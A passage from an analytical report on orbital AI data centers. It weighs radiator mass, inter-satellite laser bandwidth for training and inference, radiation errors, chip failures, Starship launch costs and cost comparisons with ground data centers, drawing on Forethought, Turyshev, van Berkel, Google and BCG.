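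The back would run at about 35°C and the chips at about 41°C, compared with 85 to 90°C for the same kind of chip under ordinary liquid cooling. Cooler chips can run faster and should last longer. But the solar cells would get hotter, because the insulation keeps their waste heat at the front. At 66°C they would be 27% efficient, compared with 30% for the same type of cell on a separate panel.

The design also needs a much larger radiator because only one face is free to emit heat. The radiator has to be as large as the solar array, whereas a separate two-sided radiator would need 27% to 41% of that area. The mass is acceptable only because the radiator also serves as the frame for the solar cells. The complete panel would weigh 3.15 kilograms per square meter, including 2.4 kilograms for the radiator and structure.

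A full satellite would be 2.2 kilometers long and 20 meters wide, and would weigh 150 tons, within the capacity of one Starship. It would supply about 112 kilowatts of computing per ton, slightly more than the 100 that Musk's plan assumes. The design is theoretical and relies on custom chips, solar cells and radiators, but it shows that Musk's figure isn't absurd.

### From area to mass

A radiator's mass matters more for launch than its area. NASA's overview lists six large radiators on the space station, at 1,123 kilograms each, that can shed 70 kilowatts in total. Four smaller ones, at 741 kilograms each, can shed up to 14 kilowatts apiece. Together, the ten radiators weigh 9.7 tons and can shed up to 126 kilowatts, or 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, the radiators for one gigawatt would weigh 77,000 tons.

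Forethought estimates that new carbon-fiber radiators could radiate about 175 watts per kilogram at 20°C, which would reduce the total to 5,700 tons. It estimates 360 watts per kilogram for thinner panels at 40°C, which would reduce the total to 2,800 tons.

About half of the improvement from 13 to 175 watts per kilogram is fairly safe to assume, because it comes from running the panels warmer. The station's radiators are meant to cool its ammonia to -40°C, and they shed an average of 195 watts per square meter at full capacity. Forethought's warmer panels would shed 633, or 3.2 times as much. The remaining improvement, a factor of about four, comes from making the panels lighter. The station's radiators weigh 15 kilograms per square meter, while Forethought assumes 3.6, including the pumps and pipes. The station's 15 excludes its pumps, tanks and rotating joints, so Forethought is assuming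 an even bigger weight saving than these figures suggest.

| Radiator | Watts per kilogram | Tons per gigawatt of heat | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station, as built | 13 | 77,000 | In use |
| NASA composite panels, as scaled up by Forethought | about 90 | 11,000 | Panels tested on the ground |
| *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, at 77°C | 100 | 10,000 | Calculation |
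| Forethought, at 20°C | 175 | 5,700 | Calculation |
| Forethought, at 40°C | 360 | 2,800 | Calculation |
| *Tether-Based Architecture*, electronics at 80°C | 400 | 2,500 | Preliminary design |

*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes the lightest design in the table. Its six-square-meter panel would shed two kilowatts of heat and weigh five kilograms, less than a kilogram per square meter.

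Forethought also estimates that if nobody improves on the station's radiators, the 
added cost per gigawatt would be more than $8 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $3.5 billion at $100 and $1.7 billion at $50. These figures are too low, because dividing each one by its launch price gives 32,000 to 35,000 tons of extra radiator, which implies 25 to 30 watts per kilogram, about double what the station achieves.

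The likely explanation is that Forethought kept the old panels but ran them warmer. It says that raising the temperature to 20°C would increase their output 2.5 times, which takes it from 13 watts per kilogram to 32.5. A gigawatt would then need 30,800 tons of radiator, 25,100 more than the 5,700 already in the budget. Forethought also adds 38% to all hardware other than chips, to allow for capacity lost when chips fail. That brings the extra mass to 34,600 tons, which would cost $8.6 billion, $3.5 billion and $1.7 billion at the three launch prices, in line with all of Forethought's figures.

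Running the old panels warmer is reasonable, since a data center doesn't need to cool its coolant to -40°C. But the factor of 2.5 assumes the whole panel is at -40°C, which is the target for ammonia leaving the panel. The ammonia enters warmer, so the real gain would be smaller. With no gain, the worst case would add about $25 billion at $250 per kilogram and $5 billion at $50. For comparison, Forethought estimates that cooling a gigawatt on the ground costs about $3 billion.

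### Where optimists and skeptics disagree

Forethought expects cooling hardware to make up only 2% to 5% of the cost of an orbital data center. Varma, a physicist, goes further in *Musk's Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore's Law Stays Slow*, saying that Musk's plan is "not a cooling bet" and depends on how quickly chips improve. Turyshev, by contrast, treats cooling as one of the main constraints on the design. The most pessimistic estimates Forethought has seen have radiators making up 60% of a satellite's mass.

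Some of the optimism about orbital data centers rests on an overestimate of how much energy cooling uses on the ground. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) repeats a claim that cooling uses 58% of a data center's energy. Forethought puts the share at 7% to 10% for Google and Meta. Google and Meta are among the most efficient operators, but they are also the kind of company that would build in orbit, and doing so would save them little electricity on cooling.

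Both sides use the same law of radiation and similar temperatures. The radiator in Turyshev's worked example in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* is nearly twice as heavy as Forethought's, even though it runs at 77°C, which is hotter than Forethought thinks practical and should make it lighter. The main reason is that Turyshev assumes five kilograms per square meter of emitting surface. Forethought assumes 3.6 kilograms per square meter of panel, or 1.8 kilograms per square meter of emitting surface, because both faces of the panel emit heat.

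The dispute is therefore mostly about how much a square meter of radiator weighs once it has pipes, hinges, valves and enough protection to last five years. Turyshev gives a range of 2 to 10 kilograms, which covers the estimates of both moderate optimists and skeptics. Cooling is clearly possible, since the space station does it every day, but nobody has flown a lightweight radiator of the size a data center needs, so it is uncertain whether one can be light enough.

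SpaceX's 150-kilowatt AI1 satellite would be a demanding test because Musk's target would limit its mass to 1.5 tons. A radiator that sheds 175 watts per kilogram would weigh about 860 kilograms, leaving 640 for the solar panels, chips, engines and everything else. One that sheds 360 watts per kilogram would weigh about 420 kilograms, which is more plausible. The space station's radiators can shed slightly less heat than AI1 would produce, and they weigh more than six times as much as the whole satellite would.

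## Data links, radiation and repairs: which computing can move

Even a satellite that can power and cool its chips may be unsuitable for some AI work. Chips on different satellites have to exchange data by laser, radiation disturbs their circuits, and nobody can replace the ones that break. Work that can't tolerate these conditions will stay on Earth and keep using power and land.

### Why training needs fast links

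During training, a model processes text in batches. After each batch, its parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, change slightly. In a large data center, thousands of racks each hold a copy of the model and use a different slice of the batch to calculate how the parameters should change. The racks then have to average their results before starting the next batch, or the copies would diverge. Engineers call this averaging an all-reduce.

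Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, considers training a trillion-parameter model on one gigawatt of chips in 8,000 racks, with a million tokens in each batch. The chips would need about three milliseconds to process a batch. About 12 terabytes would then have to cross from one half of the network to the other, which would take another 0.4 milliseconds on the ground.

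Inference needs far less coordination. Each request is independent of the others, and a few racks can answer it in seconds or minutes.

### Laser links compared with a ground network

Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. Starlink's are at the top of that range and reach up to 5,400 kilometers. Each rack in van Berkel's ground data center has 72 links of 800 gigabits per second, for a total of about 58,000 gigabits per second, while a satellite with four Starlink-class lasers would have 400.

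Van Berkel compares the ground network with two imaginary formations of about 8,000 satellites, each satellite carrying roughly one rack's worth of chips. The first is a flat sheet in which each satellite links to four others, and the second is a cube in which each links to six.

| | Ground | Sheet | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one link, in gigabits per second | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Terabytes per second between the two halves | 28,800 | 2.25 | 10 |
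| Time to move 12 terabytes | 0.4 milliseconds | 5.3 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| The same with Suncatcher's proposed links | n/a | 53 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds |
| Delay across the network, in microseconds | 4 | 1,800 | 600 |

With today's lasers, chips in the cube would compute for three milliseconds and then wait more than a second. A training run that takes three months on the ground would take about a century in the cube and more than 400 years in the sheet. The real times would be somewhat longer, because the usual all-reduce methods send data across such a grid more than once.

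Google's Suncatcher design would raise each link to about 10,000 gigabits per second, using standard data-center equipment that sends 24 colors of infrared light down one beam. That equipment needs hundreds of microwatts of light at the receiver, and a long-range link delivers only about one microwatt, so the satellites have to fly close together. At 320 meters apart, a satellite could also fit 16 beams into a 10-centimeter opening. So far, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues have sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a short path on a laboratory bench.

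Even at Suncatcher's proposed speed, the exchange would take 4 to 18 times as long as the computing. Van Berkel concludes that training the largest models cost-effectively in orbit is not credible within two or three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic.

That conclusion depends heavily on batch size. A million tokens spread over 8,000 racks is only 125 tokens per rack. A larger batch takes longer to process but doesn't require exchanging more data. With ten million tokens, the chips would compute for 30 milliseconds, and the cube with Suncatcher's links would need only slightly longer to exchange the data. Developers can't enlarge batches indefinitely, because beyond some point the model learns less from each token. With larger batches, the harder problem might be the formation itself. It would have about 100 times as many satellites as Google's example cluster and up to 48,000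 laser beams to steer, and satellites in a cube could shade one another.

Exchanging updates less often would also narrow the gap. If each satellite could train alone for 100 batches between exchanges, the cube's 400-fold shortfall with today's lasers would fall to about fourfold. Google's researchers mention work on training with less communication, but as a way to cope with network faults. The satellites' copies of the model could drift apart between exchanges, making training less effective.

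Putting more chips on each satellite doesn't solve the problem. With eight times as many chips per satellite, the cube would shrink from 20 satellites on a side to 10, and a quarter as many links would cross its middle. One 40-megawatt module of Starcloud's cabled station might hold a whole training run, since van Berkel puts the power used to train the largest models in the tens of megawatts. But that power is growing 2.2-fold a year.

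### Why inference can fit on one satellite

Inference avoids most of this if the whole model fits on one satellite. Nvidia markets its 72-processor Kyber Galaxy unit for "data center-class inference in space." Van Berkel finds that a single satellite could perform about as well as a rack on the ground, because the chips' memory speed limits inference more than the network does.

Text takes little capacity to send, though video needs far more. In 2023, NASA demonstrated a laser link from orbit to the ground at 200 gigabits per second, enough for about five million pages of text a second. Clouds can block a laser link.

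The delay is only a few milliseconds when the satellite is overhead, but satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit are never overhead at noon. For a user on the equator at midday, the nearest one is about a quarter of the way around the planet, which adds roughly 75 milliseconds to a round trip. A person using a chatbot would hardly notice, but an AI agent that queried a database on the ground a thousand times in sequence would lose more than a minute.

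Processing satellite images on board can also save time. China's Supercomputing-1 satellite is meant to cut the processing time for Earth-observation data from hours to minutes, according to Uko (2026), in *China puts AI compute into orbit with Supercomputing-1 satellite*. Thummala and Falco (2025), in *When to compute in space*, propose scoring the possible locations for a task on criteria that include how much the task shrinks its data. They also rule out processing data in orbit if privacy or security rules forbid it, however much time or money it would save.

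### Lasting damage from radiation

Radiation builds up electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which can eventually ruin the chip. A single particle can also flip a bit, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, without lasting damage.

Google's researchers tested for both by firing a proton beam at a Trillium, one of the company's AI chips, while it was running. They expect a chip in orbit behind the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum to absorb about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The memory stacked beside the processor was the first part to malfunction, at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the mission dose. The other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad, the highest dose tried and 20 times the mission dose. The researchers saw no permanent failures from accumulated dose.

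The radiation margin shrinks quickly with altitude. Forethought estimates that a chip at 800 kilometers would absorb 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year, enough to reach the memory's limit in one or two years. SpaceX's permit allows satellites as high as 1,002 kilometers.

Thicker shielding would help, and Forethought considers it cheap, estimating that a 20-millimeter shell would cost about $200,000 to launch at $500 per kilogram. But that shell would weigh about 400 kilograms, more than a quarter of the 1.5 tons that a 150-kilowatt AI1 could weigh under Musk's target.

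### Flipped bits

Error-correcting codes in memory repair most flipped bits, but not all. In Google's test, the chip made a silent error, meaning a wrong result with no warning, about once every 17 rad, or about nine times a year per chip at the expected dose. Memory errors that the codes could detect but not repair occurred once every 44 rad, or 3.4 times a year, and halted the program.

These rates are probably acceptable for inference. A chip that answered one request per second would silently corrupt about one answer in three million, and chatbots make ordinary mistakes far more often.

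Training is more vulnerable because all the chips depend on one another. In a cluster of 16,384 chips as sensitive as Trillium, an unrepairable memory error would halt some part of the work about every nine minutes. Silent errors would occur about every four minutes, and the all-reduce could spread each one to every copy of the model. Google's researchers say the effect on training needs more study.

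Forethought expects only 0.01 to 0.1 unrepairable memory errors per chip each year, or one every 5 to 53 hours across the same cluster. But it also cites Google's result as roughly one error per ten million inferences, which is about three a year for a chip running one inference per second. The two figures can't both describe the same chip. Google's measurement is better evidence, though it comes from one type of chip in an artificial beam.

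A flight test could help settle this. On October 1, 2026, Google launched a satellite carrying four of its AI chips to test how radiation, heat and physical stress affect them (Xinhua, *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026)). The satellite had returned its first AI response by the end of the month (Beals, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (2026)). The chips should have about 14 unrepairable memory errors in a year of continuous use if they are as sensitive as the one in the beam test, but probably none if Forethought's estimate is right.

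### Chips that nobody can replace

A chip that fails in orbit stays broken because no technician is there to replace it, as one would on the ground, and the solar panels and radiators that served it may go partly unused.

Forethought assumes that 9% of the working chips fail each year, which would leave 62% after five years (0.91⁵). Averaged over the five years, about 80% of the satellites' original chips would be working. A Kyber Galaxy unit that started with 72 processors would end with about 45 working, which might still be enough to run its model. To end with 72, it would have to start with 115.

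Late losses matter less than early ones because chips also become obsolete. Forethought expects new chips to do 5 to 10 times as much work per watt every few years, so an operator might retire the old ones after five years anyway.

Forethought's 9% annual failure rate comes from a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips that Meta runs on the ground. The cluster had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Counting all of them gives an annual rate of 17%, so Forethought must be using a narrower count of about 220, presumably failures of the chips and their memory. But the other failures matter in orbit too, because nobody can replace a cable or a power supply there. At 17% a year, 61% of the capacity would be gone after five years. Some of the failures may have been temporary faults that a restart could clear, however.

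Operating in orbit could raise or lower the failure rate. Satellites avoid dust and humidity, but a particle of radiation can trigger a surge of current that burns out a circuit, and launch shakes every joint. Outside a dawn-dusk orbit, satellites would also warm and cool about 27,000 times in five years as they passed through Earth's shadow, which strains solder and connectors.

Google's satellite won't resolve this question soon. If its four chips have a 9% annual failure rate, there is a 69% chance that none will fail in a year. At a 30% rate, the chance would still be 24%. A useful estimate of the failure rate requires hundreds of chips in orbit for a year or more, which the first few Starmind satellites could provide.

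### What could leave first

Processing satellite images is the easiest work to move off Earth, but the first work that could relieve power grids if moved would be answering chatbot queries and running long jobs with no urgent deadline, such as summarizing a large archive. Each query or job can run on a single satellite, and a failed chip or a flipped bit spoils only a small part of the work.

Part of training could follow inference into orbit. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and developers use the results to improve it. Making the attempts is inference, so separate satellites could do it and send the results to a cluster on the ground. After each round, the satellites would need the updated model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take 40 seconds to send over a 200-gigabit-per-second link. Developers could also adapt smaller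 models on a single satellite.

Training the largest models from scratch would stay on the ground longest. It could move if Suncatcher's links work between thousands of satellites, if developers learn to train with much less communication, or if someone builds a large station connected by cables. The memory-error rate would also have to be close to Forethought's estimate, or the software would have to recover from a fault in seconds.

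Inference alone might not use all the satellites Musk wants to launch. Van Berkel cites a McKinsey projection that the world will add well under 100 gigawatts of computing for inference in 2030, so launching 100 gigawatts a year would exceed that unless demand grew much faster.

The training that stays on Earth would also be the hardest kind of computing for a town to live beside. Van Berkel infers from growth forecasts that companies will train fewer but larger models, and each needs its chips close together. Moving inference to orbit could therefore free a lot of power overall while the largest single data centers on Earth kept growing.

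## Launch prices and the cost comparison with the ground

A company has little reason to run chatbots and other inference on satellites if the same work costs less on the ground. The biggest unknown in that comparison is the launch price, the cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit.

SpaceX's published price for a Falcon 9 launch works out to about $3,360 per kilogram, according to Turyshev. Forethought puts today's price at about $1,500 per kilogram. In Forethought's slower scenario, a gigawatt of satellites weighs about 41,000 tons, so launching them would cost more than $60 billion even at the lower price. Their chips would cost less than half as much. The case for orbital computing therefore depends on Starship making launches far cheaper.

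### How reuse lowers the price

Starship has two stages. A booster called Super Heavy does the first part of the climb and returns to the launch site. The upper stage, or ship, carries the cargo into orbit and comes back later. If SpaceX can fly each stage many times, it can spread the cost of building it over all those flights:

cost per kilogram = (booster cost ÷ booster flights + ship cost ÷ ship flights + operations) ÷ payload

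Forethought assumes that a complete Starship costs $90 million to build, and its figures imply $60 million for the booster and $30 million for the ship. Operating costs include fuel, ground crews and repairs.

| Scenario | Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Build cost per flight | Operations per flight | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expendable | 1 | 1 | $90 million | $5 million | 200 tons | $475 |
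| Booster reuse only | 10 | 1 | $36 million | $5 million | 180 tons | $228 |
| Full reuse, early | 10 | 10 | $9 million | $5 million | 150 tons | $93 |
| Full reuse, like Falcon | 25 | 25 | $3.6 million | $4 million | 150 tons | $51 |
| Full reuse, optimistic | 100 | 100 | $0.9 million | $2 million | 150 tons | $19 |

Returning a stage reduces the payload because the stage has to carry landing fuel and equipment. Even so, the cost falls by 80% over the first ten flights. After that, operations cost more than construction, accounting for $4 million of the $7.6 million cost of each flight in the Falcon-like scenario. If every ship also needed $7.5 million of heat-shield repairs after landing, the cost would rise back to about $100 per kilogram.

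Falcon is only a partial guide to Starship because SpaceX discards Falcon's upper stage on every flight. A typical Falcon booster flies about 15 times, and the record is 33. Starship's upper stage has to survive temperatures above 1,400°C on its way back from orbit, and Elon Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem."

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a similar calculation from public specifications for a later version of Starship and get about $60 per kilogram with ten flights and $15 with a hundred. They also extrapolate from SpaceX's history, in which the price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass launched has doubled. If that continued, around 180 Starship flights a year would bring the price below $200 by about 2035. With 70% fewer flights, the price would reach $300. But most of that history comes from Falcon rockets, and a new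 vehicle might not follow the same curve.

SpaceX also charges more for a launch than it spends. The Google researchers cite estimates that its profit margin could be as high as 75%, in which case a launch that costs SpaceX $60 would be priced at $240. At the same margin, Forethought's $93 would become about $370. SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost, so orbital computing might become profitable for it years before it does for Google or Starcloud.

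Competition could narrow that gap, but probably not soon. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tons, and the company has shelved its work on reusing the upper stage. Forethought doesn't expect China's largest planned rocket, Long March 9, to fly before 2030.

### What Starship has achieved

Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, on its 14th flight. It released Starlink satellites before controllers ended the mission early (Kite, 2026, *SpaceX achieves orbit with Starship Flight 14 before cutting test mission short*).

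The 15th flight, on November 13, went much better. The ship circled Earth 14 times and released 26 satellites, and the next day mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it as it descended. This was the first ship SpaceX had caught, and the company said the heat shield appeared to have worked well, according to Dunn (2026), in *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms*. SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster, but it was diverted from the launch site and came down offshore, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). Dunn reported that the booster exploded.

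SpaceX has now caught both Starship stages, the booster and the ship, but never on the same flight. It has caught boosters only three times, so no booster can have flown more than four times. A booster that flew again on the 11th test reused 24 of its 33 engines, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship • Flight 11*. The company still has to show that a ship can fly again and how much work it needs between flights.

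The November flight also seems to have carried much less than a full load. Van Berkel lists the newest Starlink model at two tons. If the 26 satellites were that model, the cargo weighed about 52 tons, roughly a third of what Forethought assumes for a reusable Starship. Test flights often carry less than the maximum, but every cost in the table depends on a full load.

### Five-year costs per gigawatt

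Forethought compares three ways of building a one-gigawatt data center on the ground with three scenarios in orbit. All six use the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware. The totals cover five years, about as long as a satellite is expected to last. Buildings and power equipment on the ground last longer, so Forethought spreads their cost over 20 years.

| Data center | Total | Computing hardware | Everything else |
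|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $25.6 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Ground, grid connection | $37.6 billion | $25.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, solar with batteries only | $42.5 billion | $25.6 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion | $25.6 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion | $25.6 billion | $9.4 billion |
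| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion | $25.6 billion | $4.7 billion |

Computing hardware, mostly chips, makes up 60% to 70% of a data center's cost on the ground and 53% to 84% in orbit, which limits how much moving to orbit can save. Even if the rest of the satellite and its launch were free, the orbital data center would cost $25.6 billion, only 30% less than the cheapest one on the ground.

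Cheap sunlight accounts for a small part of that 30%. Van Berkel estimates that energy for a gigawatt data center on the ground costs about $0.6 billion a year, or $3 billion over five years, which is 8% of the total for a data center with a grid connection. To save more than that, an orbital operator also has to spend less than a ground operator on buildings, cooling and electrical equipment.

Computing hardware is more than half of the five-year total in Van Berkel's breakdown if the other construction costs are spread over 20 years, as Forethought does. The hardware is only $12 to 20 billion of the $35 to 60 billion needed to build the data center, but spreading the rest over 20 years puts only about $6 to 10 billion of it in any five-year period. Adding $4.5 billion of running costs brings everything except computing to between $10 and 15 billion, close to Forethought's figures.

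At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, orbit costs $1.8 billion, or 5%, less than the cheapest ground option. That advantage would disappear if the satellites delivered 5% less computing than planned. At $50 per kilogram, orbit costs 18% less, but Forethought also assumes lighter servers in that scenario. They weigh 54% less than servers on the ground, compared with 17% less in the $100 scenario. The savings at either launch price would be smaller if the satellites were heavier than assumed.

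### What each price threshold means

Published estimates of the launch price at which orbital computing becomes worthwhile are based on different comparisons. The highest is $500 per kilogram, from a McKinsey analysis of Starcloud's plans cited in TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality*. Forethought considers Starcloud's own cost estimates too optimistic.

| Launch price per kilogram | What it would make roughly equal |
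|---|---|
| $500 | Computing in orbit and on the ground, in McKinsey's analysis of Starcloud |
| $250 | Solar power in orbit and off-grid solar with gas backup on the ground |
| $200 | The cost of launching a satellite and the electricity bill of a data center on the ground |
| $100 | A complete data center in orbit and one on the ground |
| $50 | Solar power in orbit and the cheapest power of any kind on the ground |

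Forethought's $250 threshold covers only the power supply. A solar array like those on Starlink satellites would cost about $1,200 to build and weigh 17.6 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies continuously. On the ground, solar panels with batteries and a gas turbine would cost $5,590 per kilowatt. The difference of about $4,400 would cover launching the 17.6 kilograms at $250 per kilogram.

The result depends heavily on what the operator would build on the ground instead. Without gas, Forethought assumes 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries for each kilowatt, enough for more than three days, and the cost rises to about $20,300. Solar power in orbit would then be cheaper at any launch price below about $1,090. An operator who won't burn gas therefore has a much stronger reason to consider orbit, at least for the power supply.

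Google's threshold of $200 per kilogram leaves out the cost of building the satellite. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that at that price, launching a satellite like a second-generation Starlink would cost $810 per kilowatt for each year it operates. American data centers pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity. At today's launch prices, launching the satellite would cost about $14,700 per kilowatt per year, according to TechTarget. The researchers say this isn't a full economic analysis, so $200 is better read as the price at which launch stops being prohibitive than as the price at which orbit becomes cheaper than the ground.

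The $100 threshold matters most for whether companies will move computation off Earth. According to Forethought's table, it is achievable after about ten flights per Starship, but only if the rest of the satellite is also cheap.

### Why other studies find orbit more expensive

Turyshev asks how much an operator could spend on building and launching each kilogram of satellite before a data center on the ground became cheaper. Excluding chips, which are needed in either case, a ground data center costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt, that allows $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for construction and launch together. Communications, operations and early failures would reduce this allowance.

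Turyshev's 40 kilograms is almost the same as the 41 in Forethought's slower scenario, and Forethought's ground costs are near the bottom of Turyshev's range. Forethought is more optimistic because it assumes cheaper satellites. In its scenario where launch costs $100 per kilogram, radiators weigh 2,800 tons and make up 8% of the mass, so a gigawatt of satellites weighs about 35,000 tons. Extra hardware to cover failed chips raises that to 48,000. Launching it all would cost $4.8 billion of the $9.4 billion that Forethought allows for everything except computing. That leaves $4.6 billion, or about $95 per kilogram, to build the satellites.

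That might be enough for solar panels, since Forethought's Starlink-style array costs about $68 per kilogram, but it also has to cover radiators, pumps, lasers, thrusters and testing. If satellites cost $500 per kilogram to build, excluding chips, the five-year total would rise from $35 billion to about $55 billion, and no plausible fall in launch prices could make up the difference.

A cost model by Andrew McCalip, head of research and development at Varda Space Industries, shows a much larger gap. In July 2026 it put the cost of a gigawatt for five years at $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground, TechTarget reported. The ground figure is lower than Forethought's figure for computing hardware alone, so the model must exclude most or all of that hardware. Adding $25.6 billion for hardware to both sides brings the ground total to $41.5 billion, in line with Forethought, and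 the orbital total to $76.7 billion. Orbit would then cost 1.8 times as much as the ground, instead of 3.2 times.

The consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimates that orbital data centers would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as ground ones today. Over 20 years, it expects a megawatt to cost $660 to $750 million in orbit and $230 to $300 million on the ground. Its estimate of chip costs is hard to reconcile with the other studies. BCG attributes about half of the orbital cost to chips. That is at least $330 million per megawatt, more than its estimate for an entire ground data center. BCG must be assuming that an orbital operator buys many more chips or much more expensive ones.

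Failures could explain part of this. BCG points out that a fault in orbit may force the operator to retire an entire satellite, and it considers failure rates as high as 30%. Forethought assumes that the operator loses 9% of the chips each year and keeps using the rest of the satellite.

BCG and Forethought also differ on how far launch prices will fall. In BCG's "realistic" path, launch prices fall by 67% over five to ten years, to about $500 per kilogram, and satellites weigh half as much. Computing in orbit would then cost 1.8 times as much as on the ground with a 30% failure rate, or 1.5 times as much with a 10% rate. With larger satellites and the full savings promised for Starship, the ratio falls to between 1.1 and 1.2. That is much closer to Forethought's estimate, though the two still disagree about whether orbit or the ground is cheaper.

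Turyshev estimates that losing 10% of satellites each year would raise the cost of each unit of computing by 27% over a five-year mission. If new chips on the ground also improve by 20% a year, the increase is 93%. The second figure overstates the disadvantage of orbit, because chips already installed on the ground fall behind new ones too. But a ground operator can replace them early and keep the building, while a satellite operator has to launch everything again.

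### How many flights it would take

The number of flights depends on how much computing each ton of satellite can support. At Musk's 100 kilowatts per ton, a gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tons and take about 67 Starship flights of 150 tons each. Van Berkel gives 50 flights, which implies 200 tons each. Forethought's slower scenario has 1,095 flights for 4 gigawatts, or about 270 per gigawatt.

| Estimate | Tons per gigawatt | Flights per gigawatt | Flights for a terawatt a year | Flights per day |
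|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 10,000 | 67 | 67,000 | 180 |
| BCG | 20,000 | 130 | 130,000 | 370 |
| Forethought, slower scenario | 41,000 | 270 | 270,000 | 750 |
| Turyshev | 34,000 to 59,000 | 230 to 390 | 230,000 to 390,000 | 620 to 1,080 |

Musk has described a path to launching a terawatt of computing every year. Even with his light satellites, that would require a Starship launch every eight minutes, and with Forethought's heavier ones, a launch every two minutes. SpaceX has flown Starship 15 times in more than three years.

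Musk's figure looks hard to reach with today's panels. It allows 10 kilograms per kilowatt for the whole satellite, while the Starlink-style array in Forethought's model would weigh 11 kilograms per kilowatt by itself when new. A lighter array that Forethought also considers would weigh about half as much, leaving some mass for radiators and chips.

Starship production could also limit the number of flights. SpaceX has discussed eventually building about 365 Starships a year. If each flew 25 times, they could make about 9,000 flights a year, enough to launch 137 gigawatts of computing with Musk's satellites or 33 gigawatts with Forethought's. A terawatt would require far more Starships or far more flights from each. In the near term, the American limit of 145 Starship launches a year would allow only about half a gigawatt with Forethought's satellites.

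Satellites also wear out. If each lasts five years, an operator that launches 100 gigawatts a year will have 500 gigawatts in orbit after five years. From then on, new launches only replace worn-out satellites, so the fleet stops growing unless the launch rate rises.

Chips may run short before rockets do, as Forethought expects. At $25.6 billion per gigawatt, the computing hardware for 100 gigawatts a year would cost about $2.6 trillion annually. The hardware for a terawatt a year would cost about $26 trillion, not far below the annual output of the United States. Chips would have to become far cheaper before anyone could afford to launch that much computing each year.

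### When orbit might become cheaper

Forecasts of when orbital computing will match ground-based computing on cost range from late 2027 to well beyond 2035. Musk made the earliest in October 2025, when he estimated two to three years. SpaceX was more cautious in the prospectus for its June 2026 public share sale. The company said deployment could begin "as early as 2028" but warned that the project "may not achieve commercial viability," TechTarget reported.

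In May 2026, Forethought expected orbital data centers to become competitive between 2029 and 2031 if Starship stayed on track. The November catch fits that schedule. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect launch prices to reach $200 per kilogram by about 2035, still twice Forethought's threshold for a complete data center. BCG doesn't expect orbit to match the ground this decade, and in its realistic scenario orbit still costs about 50% more a decade from now. Turyshev gives no date and thinks orbit could compete for general computing only under a narrow set of conditions.

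Forethought's range seems reasonable for SpaceX's own satellites, provided they are cheap to build. Customers who pay SpaceX for launches would probably wait longer.

### Whether grid delays could move computing sooner

Some people think companies will move computation to orbit before it becomes cheaper than computing on the ground, because they can't get power on the ground quickly enough. Patrick Bowen, who runs the chip company Neurophos, told TechTarget that SpaceX "just needs to be faster." Grid connections can take five years in many parts of the United States, and the International Energy Agency warns that new transmission lines can take four to eight years.

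A company that can't get a grid connection can build its own power supply on the ground instead of going to space. Forethought notes that xAI opened its Memphis data center in 122 days, using on-site gas generators. In Forethought's model, solar panels with gas backup cost slightly less than a grid connection, so a long wait for the grid is not enough to make orbit attractive.

A shortage of gas turbines would do more to help orbit compete. Manufacturers have backlogs of several years, and Bowen puts the wait for generators at nearly a decade. A company on the ground could still use solar panels and batteries, at $42.5 billion per gigawatt instead of $36.8 billion with gas. Interpolating linearly between Forethought's scenarios for launch prices of $250 and $100 per kilogram suggests that orbit would match the cost of solar and batteries at about $185 per kilogram, compared with about $120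 for gas. These figures are rough because the satellites are also lighter in the $100 scenario. A turbine shortage might bring cost parity forward by a few years at most, and only if Starship were already flying cheaply.

Deploying in orbit also has to be faster in practice than building on the ground. Putting a gigawatt in orbit takes between 67 and 390 Starship flights, and nobody yet mass-produces the satellites. For the next few years, a company can almost certainly add power sooner in a desert than in space.

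SpaceX may still build orbital data centers early. Forethought points out that it could accept losses at first to win customers and establish its design while no other company can launch as cheaply. BCG thinks governments would pay extra to keep sensitive data from passing through other countries, and satellite operators would pay extra to process images in orbit. It expects the largest market to be AI work that can wait, such as translating documents or generating video in bulk. It projects that orbital data centers will win 10% to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040, even if they never become the cheaper option.

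## What orbital computing still takes from Earth

Once a satellite is running, it takes no electricity, land or cooling water from the people below. Its burden on Earth comes from building, launching and disposing of it. SpaceX told the FCC in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that orbital data centers are "the most environmentally responsible choice" for meeting demand for AI. One way to check that claim is to follow one gigawatt of satellites from the factory to re-entry.

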